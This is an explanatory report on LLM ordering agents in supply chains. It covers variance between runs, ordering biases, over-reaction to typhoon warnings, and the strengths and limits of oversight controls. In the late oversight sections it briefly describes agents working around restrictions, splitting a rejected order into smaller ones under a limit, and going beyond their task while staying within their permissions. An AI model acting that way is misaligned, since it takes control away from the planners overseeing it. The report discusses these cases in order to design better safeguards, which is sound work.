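The variation between games led Long and colleagues to define the agent bullwhip, which is the growth, across echelons and over time, of differences between an agent's decisions in repeated runs of the same situation. The ordinary bullwhip effect compares different weeks of one game. To measure the agent bullwhip, they take one week, such as week 15, and compare the orders placed in that week across all 30 games. For echelon *k* in week *t*, the ratio is

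Ψ = variance across games of echelon *k*'s order ÷ variance across games of the order from the echelon below it

where "below" means one step closer to the customer. A ratio above 1 means that the differences are growing. For example, if the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of four games, the variance is 0.5. If the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12, its variance is 8 and the ratio is 16. Both average 8 cases, so a manager who looked only at averages would see nothing wrong.

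With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed from game to game, but the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The differences also grew as the weeks passed. An agent that orders three extra cases in week 5 has more stock in week 8, so it faces a different situation from then on. More practice within a game did not make the agents' orders more consistent.

Customer demand also varies in real life, so Long and colleagues split the variance of an order into two parts:

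Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)]

where *q* is the order and *D* is the history of customer demand. The demand part, on the left, measures how much the average order changes when demand changes. The decision part measures how much orders still vary when demand is the same. Suppose a factory agent orders 90 or 110 cases after a quiet spring and 190 or 210 after a busy one, all with equal probability. The total variance is 2,600, of which 2,500 comes from demand and 100 from the agent. Better information about demand could reduce the 2,500, but it does nothing directly about the 100.

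To isolate the effect of ordering decisions, Long and colleagues ran games in which customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between games, and the differences were larger closer to the factory.

Their theoretical model suggests how quickly this noise could build up in the washing powder example. If each agent's target varies randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 boxes, the standard deviation of orders would be about 14 boxes at the retailer, at least 32 at the manufacturer's warehouse and at least 66 at the factory. The retailer's figure is above 10 because ordering 10 extra boxes today means ordering 10 fewer tomorrow.

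A common way to make LLMs more consistent is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples per order, but it didn't noticeably reduce the variation between games. Taking the median gave similar results.

Voting works when an LLM usually gives a good answer and occasionally gives a bad one. It's much less useful when the LLM's answers are split. If about half the samples are 8 cases and half are 20, the winner can change from one vote to the next, even with 100 samples. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most samples share, and Long and colleagues found that untrained agents tended to overreact to unfilled orders and neglect stock that was already on its way. Any variation that remains after the vote then grows as it passes up the chain.

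Amar's experiments with three small models from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In games with a fire at the last supplier, she ran GPT-6 Luna twice on each of three sequences of customer demand. For one sequence, the variance of the last supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. With only three sequences, even the apparent effect of the fire changed between runs.

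Some of the variation in her first round came from technical failures. When the connection to an LLM failed or its answer was cut short, the software recorded an order of zero, which happened in 22 of 288 decisions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A company's ordering system could make the same mistake. The next order would then have to make up the difference, and the supplier might mistake it for a jump in demand. Software should flag a missing or incomplete answer for a planner to handle instead of recording an order of zero.

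### Spending caps, shared data and training

Long and colleagues tested several ways to improve the agents without changing the LLM. Three of these methods changed the mean cost in 20-week games as follows.

| LLM | Spending cap | Current customer demand shared | Goal reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −39% | −38% | −44% |
| GPT-5 mini | −25% | −18% | +22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | −41% | −25% | −15% |
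| Qwen | −3% | −7% | +70% |

The rewording told agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs. Long and colleagues call its effect on the more advanced models negligible, but their detailed results show costs rising by more than a fifth for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for Qwen. A company that changes its agents' instructions should therefore retest the agents, even if the new wording seems to mean the same thing.

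The spending cap is a guardrail, written in a few lines of code, that limits how much an agent can spend during the game. An agent that has run out of stock may order far too much, and the cap prevents this. In the 25-week games with Qwen-3 4B, the cap reduced the mean cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the mean to 12%.

However, Long and colleagues set the cap at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real company has to estimate it. If the cap is too high, the agent can still over-order, and if it is too low, the agent can't order enough when sales really do double. A cap on the whole season's orders would also let an agent use most of it on one enormous order in the first week, so a company would probably want a weekly limit too.

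Sharing current customer demand helped every LLM in the table. The washing powder example shows why. If the warehouse and the factory can see that shoppers buy 100 boxes a day, neither has a reason to raise its target. After the retailer mistakenly orders 300 boxes, they also order 300 each, instead of 500 and 900. Sharing a forecast, however, can spread the error. If the retailer shares its forecast of 130 instead of its sales, all three raise their targets and the orders become 300, 450 and 600.

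Giving agents more data did not always help. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced LLMs did worse with this information than with the current week's demand alone. Long and colleagues also found that telling agents about stock levels and stock in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

Other researchers found the opposite. When Jiang and colleagues let agents see each other's stock and unfilled orders, the mean variance of orders fell by about half for DeepSeek-V3 and by more than half for GPT-5. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also reported large reductions from sharing information about partners, although GPT-4o began to copy its partners. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues told their agents how customer demand varied, so the agents had less reason to treat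 other companies' stock levels as clues about it. Until somebody tests this directly, a company can't assume that more data will help its agents.

The largest improvement came from further training. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play batches of simulated games with random demand. They compared the costs that followed each decision with those in other games at the same week and position, then adjusted the model to make decisions that led to lower costs more likely. After training, the mean cost in the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952 and the highest from 2,847 to 1,353, while the standard deviation halved to 13% of the mean. Training made the agents about as consistent as the spending cap did, at considerably lower cost. Adding the cap to the trained agents helped only slightly more.

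Training a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone gave worse results than no training at all. Long and colleagues conclude that good training needs cost data from the whole supply chain, but their successful version also scored each agent on its own later costs. The clearest difference is that the successful version trained one shared model on the experience of all four positions, so the model that ran the factory had also learned from running the shop. Whichever explanation is right, a retailer can't easily train such a model alone, because it would need its suppliers' data or a realistic simulation of their businesses.

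### Ordering biases in older and newer models

Some ordering errors start with a single decision, before any supplier is involved. Researchers study these with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders once, before knowing demand, and throws away whatever is left. In one version from *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), an item costs 9 francs and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Because each leftover costs three times as much as a missed sale, the best order is 75. GPT-4 ordered 175 on average, compared with 134 for people in an earlier experiment.

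The mistake is expensive because an order of 75 earns about 114 francs on average, while an order of 175 loses about 84. When the item cost only 3 francs, GPT-4 ordered too little, choosing 182 instead of 225. In both cases the orders were too close to 150, the average demand. A planning agent with this bias would hold too little safety stock of its most profitable products and too much of its least profitable ones. Liu and colleagues report that the bias persisted even when they gave the LLMs the correct formula.

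Zhao and colleagues found the same pull towards average demand in most of the five LLMs they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite didn't show it, yet had the worst bullwhip effect of the five in the Beer Game, so a good result on single orders doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a chain. Liu and colleagues found that LLMs were more prone than people to another bias, chasing the latest demand figure, while Zhao and colleagues found that they were less prone to it.

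Like people, LLMs in a supply chain also tend to give too little weight to stock they have ordered but not yet received. Jiang and colleagues found this in every set-up they tested, even though the agents had information on how demand varied. When they upgraded the LLM at only the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, that company's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. Upgrading only the retailer, which observes customer demand directly, helped somewhat, and upgrading every company helped most. A manufacturer could therefore report a saving from a better agent while its suppliers and customers faced higher costs.

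The LLMs in these studies and in Long and colleagues' experiments are all now at least a generation old. Amar's three small models are newer. In games without a fire, their retailer orders varied 7 to 18 times as much as demand, and their orders at the last supplier varied 13 to 130 times as much, mainly because of batching. One typical retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units over 12 periods, although customers bought about 12 each period and frequent orders cost nothing extra.

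Joo and colleagues tested larger models and got very different results. They mainly studied how agents react to typhoon warnings, but they also ran the chain in normal weather. In those runs, orders varied less than customer demand at every echelon with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so by this measure there was no bullwhip effect.

The chains still cost more than the order-up-to policy, by 4% with Terra, 16% with Sol, 44% with Opus and 77% with Sonnet. Opus and Sonnet cost more mainly because they held too much stock. An agent that ordered 100 boxes every day whatever happened would cause no bullwhip, but it would need a large stock to cope with busy weeks. Sonnet was closest to this, correcting less than a tenth of any gap in its stock each day. It also gave stock on order very little weight, while Terra gave it 69% to 90% of the weight it should have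 had. All four LLMs did better than a rule that imitates how people order, which cost more than twice as much as the order-up-to policy.

These tests used ten demand sequences and a setting that limited how much the LLMs reasoned, so stronger models with more time to reason might close the gap. For now, the results add to the case for using a formula when demand is steady.

Some commercial agents leave the calculation to conventional software, as o9's design does. Qi and colleagues describe how JD.com's agent can call the company's existing forecasting functions instead of making its own prediction. Such agents should avoid most of the arithmetic errors in these experiments, but not the effects of a wrong forecast.

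The Beer Game is also simpler than a real supply chain. It has only one product, each company has one supplier, orders can't be cancelled, and no planner oversees them. The rules also rule out the simplest remedy, which is for the supplier to call the customer and ask why its order has doubled.

### Agents that negotiate

Several researchers have let agents communicate with each other. Joo and colleagues cite work by Valeria Jannelli and colleagues, who found that agents that negotiate a consensus can reduce the bullwhip effect. For example, suppose a washing powder manufacturer's agent receives an order for 300 boxes. It queries the buyer's agent about whether sales have risen, and the buyer's agent reports that shoppers still buy 100 a day. The two agents could then agree to spread the extra boxes over several days or cancel them.

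Communication alone is not enough to keep orders stable, though. Amar gave her agents a public message board. They used it mostly to share their orders, stock and forecasts (170 to 207 of each LLM's 288 messages), yet orders still swung widely. She didn't run the same games without the board, so it may still have reduced the swings.

Agents that can negotiate might also make agreements that harm customers, such as holding back stock to keep prices high. Amar's rules prohibited side payments, and her keyword searches found no agent that proposed one. But the agents had information that the game recorded violations, and they had no way to transfer money, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would behave in a real negotiation.

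An agent can also defend a mistaken order without lying. If the retailer's agent wrongly forecasts that customers will buy 130 boxes a day, it will confirm the order for 300 when the manufacturer's agent checks it. It may even persuade the manufacturer to raise its own forecast. The manufacturer's agent would do better to request the number of boxes sold yesterday.

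## How agents react to warnings of disruption

The Beer Game mostly tests how agents handle ordinary demand, but vendors often present disruption as the main reason to buy an agent. Wilson reported that disruption was driving Blue Yonder's shift to supervised agents, and Gartner expects companies to resolve 60% of disruptions without human intervention by 2031. Unlike an ordering formula, an LLM agent can read a weather forecast, so it could prepare for a port closure several days ahead, but it could also spend money preparing for a closure that never happens.

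Joo and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether such warnings help. Their starting point was a set of games with normal weather, in which the agents caused no bullwhip effect.

### A typhoon and an import port

The simulated chain consists of an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. A port lies between the factory and the importer, so a closure cuts off the importer's supply, but the wholesaler and retailer can still receive whatever the companies above them have in stock. Shoppers buy 0 to 8 units a day, averaging 4. A unit in stock costs 0.5 a day and a unit owed to a customer costs 1.0.

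On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for about three days. An update on day 15 either raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. On day 16, the port authority announces whether the port will close from day 17 to day 19. The warnings are accurate in that the port closes in 70% of the cases with a 70% warning. After a closure, the port takes until about day 31 to clear the waiting cargo.

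The researchers took these odds from records of 240 typhoons and daily ship arrivals at 136 ports. Storms that passed within 400 km of a port disrupted its traffic 46% of the time. A three-day closure is severe, close to the worst tenth of cases.

The importer has little time to prepare. Its orders take four days to arrive, so only extra orders placed on days 11 and 12 can get through before the port closes.

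Joo and colleagues ran the chain with and without warnings, using the same four LLMs and ten demand sequences as in normal weather, again at low reasoning effort. In each run, one LLM controlled all four companies through separate agents, which were told to minimise the total cost of the whole chain. Whenever an agent received exactly the same prompt again, the software reused its earlier answer. The runs with and without a warning were therefore identical until day 11, so chance differences could not build up before the warning arrived.

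### How much extra stock a warning justifies

For comparison, the researchers gave an order-up-to policy a simple way to respond. While a warning is in force, the importer raises its stock target by the sales it can expect to lose:

buffer = probability of closure × days closed × daily demand = 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units

The buffer rises to 8.4 units if the chance rises to 70% and falls to 3.6 if it drops to 30%.

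Over 1,000 demand sequences, the best response was half this buffer, which saved 6.3 per run on average, about 1% of the chain's cost. The full buffer roughly broke even, and a buffer four times as large lost 110.9.

Extra stock is less useful than the formula suggests, even if the port closes. After a 70% warning and a closure, the full buffer reduces the cost of late deliveries by 41.9 at the importer, wholesaler and retailer, but it adds 16.0 in storage costs at those companies and 13.4 in costs at the factory, which can't fill the importer's extra orders immediately. The net saving is 12.5, compared with 16.5 for half the buffer. If the port stays open after the same warning, the full buffer costs the chain 18.0. When Joo and colleagues varied the length of the closure, the accuracy of the update and other settings one at a time, the best choice was always a quarter or half of the buffer.

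### What the agents did

The table covers the ten demand sequences that the LLMs faced. It counts the extra orders that all four companies placed from day 11 to day 15 when the update raised the chance of disruption to 70%. The formula's totals are larger than its buffers because the factory also makes more to fill the importer's extra orders.

| Who places the orders | Extra units ordered | Cost of a closure with no warning | Average change in cost from the warning |
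|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, half buffer | 7.0 | 55.1 | −7.8 |
| Formula, full buffer | 14.0 | 55.1 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 47.3 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 37.2 | +26.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 15.0 | +61.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 14.0 | +169.4 |

The warning raised the average cost of every LLM chain, by about 3% for Terra, 4% for Sol, 7% for Opus and 16% for Sonnet. Costs rose on all ten demand sequences for Opus and Sonnet, and only their increases were statistically significant. Costs rose on seven sequences for Sol and five for Terra, so their average increases could be due to chance. The formula's gain of 7.8 could also be due to chance, but a similar gain is clear over the 1,000 sequences.

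Opus and Sonnet also had the least to gain from a warning. They held so much stock in normal weather that an unexpected closure cost them little, yet they bought more than the others after the warning. Since the port closes half the time, the typhoon costs the formula's chain an average of 27.6 on these sequences. The warning cost the Opus chain more than twice that and the Sonnet chain more than six times. The typhoon's average cost over the 1,000 sequences is higher, about equal to the Opus chain's loss from the warning and about a third of the Sonnet chain's.

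All four LLMs responded to the update, ordering more on average after the chance rose to 70% than after it fell to 30%. But when it fell, the formula with the full buffer ordered 1.9 units less than normal to shed some of its extra stock, while Terra ordered about the normal amount and Sonnet still ordered 5.4 units more than normal. By then the agents had already placed most of their extra orders. In the 12 days after the authority announced that the port would stay open, the LLM chains carried 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the formula's chain.

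These false alarms caused 83% of Terra's loss and 90% of Sol's, but less than half of Opus's and Sonnet's. Even when the port closed, no LLM chain saved money on average.

Ten sequences are enough to detect Sonnet's loss, but not to measure small effects. Amar had the same problem with her simulated fire, whose apparent effect on the agents changed between runs. The fire also roughly tripled the swings in upstream orders under an order-up-to policy, so LLMs are not the only ordering method that performs badly during a disruption.

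### Stocking up away from the port

The formula places the buffer at the importer, so the retailer and wholesaler order nothing extra, but the LLM agents at these two companies ordered more. After a 70% update, their combined extra orders had reached 1.7 units with Terra, 7.7 with Sol, 12.4 with Sonnet and 15.7 with Opus. A Sonnet retailer cited the possible closure as a reason to order "slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer".

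When a retailer orders extra stock after a storm warning, that stock ultimately comes from the importer. Suppose the importer buys 6 extra units before the storm, and the wholesaler then orders 6 extra from the importer. The importer enters the port closure with no more stock than if it had ignored the warning. If the wholesaler keeps ordering extra while the port is closed, the importer falls behind and can't catch up until the port has cleared its queue.

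The same thing happens with the formula. When all four companies added the full buffer, the warning cost the chain 62.8 on average, and no buffer size the researchers tried made the warning worthwhile. When a closure followed a 70% warning, late deliveries fell from 65.7 to 38.0 unit-days at the retailer but rose from 107.9 to 146.6 at the importer. One unit-day is one unit owed for one day.

Shoppers waited less, even though the chain as a whole paid more. A late unit costs the same in the experiment whether a shopper or a wholesaler is waiting for it, but a retailer that cares mostly about its shoppers might reasonably stock up anyway. Real companies tend to minimise their own costs, while these agents were told to consider all four companies. Competition for the importer's stock could therefore be worse in practice.

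This competition explains most of Sonnet's loss when the port closed after a 70% warning. The wholesaler ordered more before and during the closure, and the importer's late deliveries tripled from 63.7 to 191.3 unit-days. This increase accounts for 127.6 of the 204.0 that the warning added to the chain's cost.

Sonnet's timing was poor too. It placed only 27% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, compared with 51% for Terra. While the port was closed, its importer ordered about 2.2 more units a day, none of which could arrive until the port reopened. Opus ordered more extra stock before the closure but lost much less, and formula buffers of the same size as Sonnet's reaction lost only 23.0 to 36.7, so the amount of extra stock was a small part of Sonnet's problem. A more likely cause is that Sonnet neglected stock already on order and kept ordering when it should have waited, but a comparison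 of four LLMs can't prove this.

### Drug shortages and hurricane alerts

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reaction in a simulated drug market. LLM agents played the manufacturers, a group of hospitals buying the drug, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which issues public alerts about shortages. When the FDA agent warned of possible shortages instead of waiting for confirmed ones, the hospitals' average stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%. Total supply hardly changed, because manufacturers were too unsure of future demand to add capacity.

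Stockpiling made sense for the hospitals, since running out of the drug cost them more than storing it. The researchers told the buyer agent that patient safety came first and that it could stockpile, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent with ordinary instructions would behave. Alerts were useful once a shortage was under way. In a test on real cases that began with a manufacturer stopping production, simulated shortages with alerts lasted 4.5% longer than the real ones, compared with 19.1% longer without alerts. With no public information, hospitals kept stockpiling and manufacturers were even more cautious about expanding.

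LLMs don't always over-react, though. *CyPortQA* (Kuai, Wu et al., 2025) gave seven older models hurricane forecasts from 90 real storms and asked how US ports should prepare. The models recommended too little more often than too much. GPT-4o chose the correct Coast Guard alert level 35% of the time, too low a level 37% of the time and too high a level 27% of the time. When it had to propose restrictions on ships and port facilities, another LLM graded 62% of its answers as too weak and 2% as too strong.

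Joo and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the difference. A question about an alert level needs one answer, while an ordering agent decides every day and can add a little more stock each time. The port study also used older models and required them to know detailed Coast Guard procedures, while ordering extra stock takes no specialist knowledge. A company therefore can't infer from one kind of test how an agent will behave in the other.

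### The case for a fast response

The best argument for agents is speed. In the typhoon experiment, the importer had two days to order. The average company needs five days to respond to a disruption, according to a survey of 1,800 supply chain leaders in Kinaxis' *New Research Finds 83% of Supply Chains Can’t Respond to Disruptions*. An importer that took five days would order on day 16, too late for anything to arrive before the port closed. The figure is the leaders' own estimate from December 2023, and Kinaxis, which paid for the survey, sells software for faster responses. Even so, a delay of several days is plausible when employees have to gather information from many suppliers.

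AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup (2026), in *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach*, tested a system of AI agents that reads a news article, finds the countries, industries and companies affected, and searches a database for links to a carmaker's suppliers and their suppliers, up to four steps away. The system then scores the risk to each direct supplier and recommends keeping, monitoring or replacing it. In 30 invented scenarios involving Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the analysis took 3.83 minutes on average and cost about 8 cents.

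The system can find risks that a planner might miss or might need weeks to trace by hand. Given an article about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it found no direct Mercedes-Benz suppliers in either country. But it found that Johnson Matthey, which supplies Mercedes-Benz with catalysts, depended on the Russian mining company Norilsk Nickel.

AlMahri and colleagues compare the 3.83 minutes with Kinaxis' five days, which would make the agents nearly 1,900 times as fast. But the five days is how long surveyed companies said they take to respond, while the 3.83 minutes is only how long the agents took to produce a recommendation. A researcher had already chosen the article and built the supplier database, and a manager still had to approve the plan. The tests compared the agents' answers with those of human experts who followed the same scoring rules, so they show that the agents applied the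 rules accurately most of the time, but not that replacing a supplier would have saved money.

The other evidence on speed is weaker. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that agents can cut the time from detecting a problem to acting on it from days to minutes, but they give no measurements. Metzger works for SAP, which sells such agents. They also warn that a badly governed system can make wrong decisions "at greater speed and scale". PYMNTS's *How AI Erased a $184 Billion Supply Chain Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a C.H. Robinson tool can assess a supply chain in 25 to 30 minutes instead of four weeks, but the tool is for finding savings, so this is weak evidence about emergencies.

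Speed alone didn't help the agents in the typhoon experiment. They all received the warning on day 11 and could respond the same day, but they still lost money. Fast detection is most valuable when the response is clearly right, such as asking a supplier whether it has been hit. It also helps when something has already gone wrong, as with the lost shipments in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*.

### What the simulations leave out

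A commercial planning platform would probably do better than these agents. In a design like o9's, the LLM would read the typhoon warning and pass the probability to an optimiser, which would calculate the extra stock. That could prevent most of the over-ordering if the optimiser covered the whole chain. An optimiser that planned only for the retailer might still order extra stock.

Guardrails could also help. A spending cap would limit total spending, but it wouldn't stop a wholesaler from taking the importer's stock with orders each within the cap. A more useful rule would let only sites that receive goods through the port raise their targets. This rule is easy to enforce within one company, but much harder when the importer and retailer are separate businesses.

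The agents couldn't cancel orders, which made false alarms more expensive. Cancellation would have been of limited help, though, because orders take two days to reach a supplier. When the update arrived on day 15, suppliers already had the orders from days 11 to 13. The retailer, wholesaler and importer could have withdrawn only their day 14 orders without asking for goods back.

No person reviewed the orders either. A planner who knew where the port was could have asked why the retailer needed more stock, but each order was only a unit or two above normal and might have gone unnoticed.

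The simulation may also understate what agents can do. The agents could change only their order sizes, so they couldn't reroute goods through another port, which may be the better response if it costs less than the expected delay. Joo and colleagues also used only one wording of the instructions, and different wording or more reasoning might have led the agents to order less.

Joo and colleagues recommend testing a company's agents on false alarms as well as real port closures, and checking whether agents at sites the port doesn't supply directly stock up anyway. A planner could replay last year's typhoon warnings, including those after which the port stayed open, and compare the agents' orders with what the company needed.

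## What human oversight can catch

Most controls on agents apply to one action at a time, so they are good at stopping a single absurd order but much worse at stopping many orders that are each slightly wrong, like the small extra orders in the typhoon experiment.

| Control | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An ordering agent that tries to add a new supplier | A wrong order to an existing supplier |
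| Value limit | A $50,000 order when the limit is $5,000 | An order the agent should have placed but didn't |
| Approval threshold | A large order that looks wrong to a planner | A large order that looks right because the stock record is false |
| Exception queue | A case that matches a rule, such as a forecast that jumps by 40% | A case that no rule describes |
| Sampling of completed decisions | A mistake that recurs often | A rare mistake |
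| Log | More errors with the same cause, once someone finds one | An error that nobody suspects |
| Rollback | A wrong setting or stock reservation | Goods that have already left |
| Stop switch | Further orders from a faulty agent | Orders that suppliers already have |

### Limits on a single action

Permissions determine which systems an agent can use and what it can do in them. An ordering agent might be able to read stock records and create purchase orders, but not add suppliers or change prices. These limits prevent many strange failures with little effort. However, most ordering errors are ordinary orders for the wrong quantity. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, warns that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond their task. For example, an agent told to restock washing powder at one warehouse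 might restock all ten.

A company can set an approval threshold, above which an order goes to a planner, and a higher value limit, above which the software refuses it. For example, the agent could place orders under $500 itself, and a planner could approve those up to $5,000.

The amount an agent spends or charges is often a poor measure of risk, though. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes an automated pricing failure that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A minimum price would have prevented these sales, but a cap on the value of each sale would not, because each was for only a penny. Similarly, a spending limit can't catch an agent that wrongly orders nothing, so the company needs a separate alert for products that will run out before the next delivery.

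A threshold also depends on the same records as the agent. If the pack size is wrong, as in the earlier order for 240 cases of 12, a limit on days of sales can fail just as a spending limit can. Software can catch the error before the goods ship by comparing the order total with the total on the supplier's confirmation, which would be about 12 times as large.

### Instructions and enforced limits

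A company that wants to limit its agent to $500 per order can write the limit in the agent's instructions or set it in the ERP system that receives the orders. With a written instruction, the LLM might stop applying the limit in a long conversation, apply it to each line of an order instead of the total, or make an exception for an urgent case. The ERP system compares the order total with the limit for the agent's account and rejects anything higher.

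Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the AI company's Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions, though with minimal real-world impact. This finding is a general reason to enforce limits.

An ERP limit also covers orders that arrive by an unexpected route, such as from a second agent using the same account. But the agent needs its own account, because if it uses a planner's login with a $50,000 limit, the ERP system will apply that limit. No ERP setting can stop an agent from emailing a supplier to ask for 500 more boxes, which the supplier may treat as an order, so the company also has to restrict what the agent can send.

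*Let the Agent Do It?* also notes that agents, by design, look for another way to finish a task after someone refuses permission. If the system rejects a $2,000 order, for example, the agent can split it into four $500 orders that are each within the limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by proposing approvals based on an action's consequences. A simple version for ordering is a weekly limit on the total for each product and supplier, like the spending cap that reduced costs in the Beer Game.

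### Many small errors

An error in a shared input is harder to catch than a split order. Suppose a company sells 100 boxes a day of each of its 20,000 products and pays $4 a box. A normal day's order for one product is $400, and a planner must approve anything over $1,000. A faulty update then raises every forecast by 5%. With a five-day lead time, each stock target rises by 25 boxes, so the next order is for 125 boxes, or $500. No order comes near the threshold, but together the orders include $2 million of stock the company doesn't need.

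An alert on total daily orders would catch a jump from $8 million to $10 million. But if the forecasts drift upwards over ten days, the daily total is only about $8.2 million, which is 2.5% above normal and easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

Comparing forecasts with sales works better, provided the company combines many products. Earlier, demand for washing powder over five days had a standard deviation of about 91 boxes, equivalent to about 41 boxes a day. For that one product, it would take about nine months of sales before a daily error of 5 boxes stood out clearly from chance (at two standard errors). Across 20,000 products with similar variation, the standard error of the average for a single day is

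41 ÷ √20,000 = 0.29 boxes

so an average error of 5 boxes is 17 standard errors. In practice, the weather and holidays affect many products at once, so the company might need weeks of data to be sure. It would still find the fault long before a planner noticed it in individual orders.

The comparison has to record whether each forecast was too high or too low. A forecast that is 30 boxes too high one day and 30 too low the next has large errors but no bias, while one that is 5 too high every day makes excess stock build up. Calculating the average error separately for each supplier, warehouse and product group also helps, because a fault that affects only 50 products can be hidden in an average across 20,000.

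### Two thousand reviews a day

An exception queue is the list of cases waiting for a planner to review. A grocer with 100 stores, each stocking 2,000 products, makes 200,000 ordering decisions a day if it makes one for each product in each store. If the software flags 1% of them, planners have 2,000 cases to review. At two minutes each, this takes about 67 hours, or the full working day of nine or ten people. Three planners working seven hours each would have about 38 seconds per case.

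The other 198,000 decisions take effect without review. If 0.1% are wrong, 198 bad decisions go through every day. At an average of $40 each, they cost the grocer about $2.9 million a year.

More careful reviewers can't reduce this number, because they never see these cases. Flagging another 1% of decisions at random, or 2,000, would take 67 more hours of review and find about two of the errors. If the grocer could instead identify 2,000 decisions of which 5% were wrong, the same work could find 100. How well the rules choose cases to flag matters much more than how many they flag. It would also help to know how often planners would be wrong, because an error rate of 0.1% might be an improvement on theirs.

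*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It argues from a thought experiment that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer gets tired and starts approving everything. This idea can help planners decide what to check. Suppose a $3,000 order of strawberries has a 2% chance of being a total loss, while an order of washing powder has a 10% chance of an error that would cost $370 in storage. The expected loss is $60 for the strawberries and $37 for the powder, so a planner with time to check only one should check the strawberries.

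A planner can get some information about the decisions that nobody flagged by checking a random sample of completed decisions against the evidence. This is an inefficient way to find rare errors. If 0.1% of decisions are wrong, checking a sample of 1,000 takes 33 hours, and the sample has only a 63% chance of including a bad decision. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. But if 5% of the orders to one supplier are wrong, a sample of 60 of those orders has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong order. Sampling is therefore best for finding mistakes that are common in part of the business and for estimating the overall error rate.

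### Logs, rollback and the stop switch

Once planners find a bad order in a sample, a log can help them find others like it, but it is of little use for errors that nobody has started to look for. For example, if the order was wrong because the agent used a lead time of 5 days after the manufacturer had changed it to 15, a planner can search the log for every order to that manufacturer that used the old figure.

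Rollback restores an earlier state, such as yesterday's stock targets. This can be quick for a setting, but it can't undo a shipment that has already left. Even a reversal that involves no goods can cause trouble if later decisions depended on the mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly reserves 500 boxes for one store, and another agent then promises 200 of them to that store's customers. Cancelling the reservation would break those promises. Cancelling thousands of purchase orders on the same morning could also make suppliers think demand has collapsed.

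A stop switch prevents the agent from taking new actions, but it may not stop what the agent has already started. For example, if the planning platform turns planned orders into real ones at midnight, stopping the agent at six in the evening won't stop the orders it planned that afternoon unless the switch also stops the midnight job.

Stopping an agent can also cause shortages. In the washing powder example, the company orders 100 boxes a day and keeps a safety stock of 150. If it orders nothing for two days, customers notice no difference at first because earlier orders are still arriving. Five days after the stop began, the warehouse misses the first of two deliveries and its stock falls to 50 boxes. The next day it is 50 boxes short. A company therefore needs a fallback when it stops an agent, such as an order-up-to policy with settings that a planner has already checked.

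### Approving without checking

Approval thresholds and exception queues depend on careful review, but reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which an automated aid sometimes failed to warn its users of a problem. People with the aid missed 41% of these problems, while people who monitored everything themselves missed 3%.

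The same article reports a recent experiment by Anthropic with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. While 1,053 paid professional testers were working with the agent, researchers secretly replaced a routine request for permission with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests.

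These figures may exaggerate the problem for planners. The testers worked in isolated environments and may have felt little was at stake, whereas a planner has to deal with the consequences of a bad order. Anthropic also released the results when it replaced manual approval with automatic checks as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But the decline over a session is a serious concern for a planner with hundreds of similar orders to review.

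Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users rejected 39% of the agent's multi-step plans. Plans may be easier to judge, or people may expect to revise a plan before work starts. In either case, a planner can learn more from one proposal to move 40 stores to a new supplier than from 40 separate orders.

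An approval request should also explain the result of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. An approval screen that shows only "240 units" has the same weakness. Adding "enough for four months, no cancellation after noon" gives the planner a reason to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends telling users whether they can undo an action.

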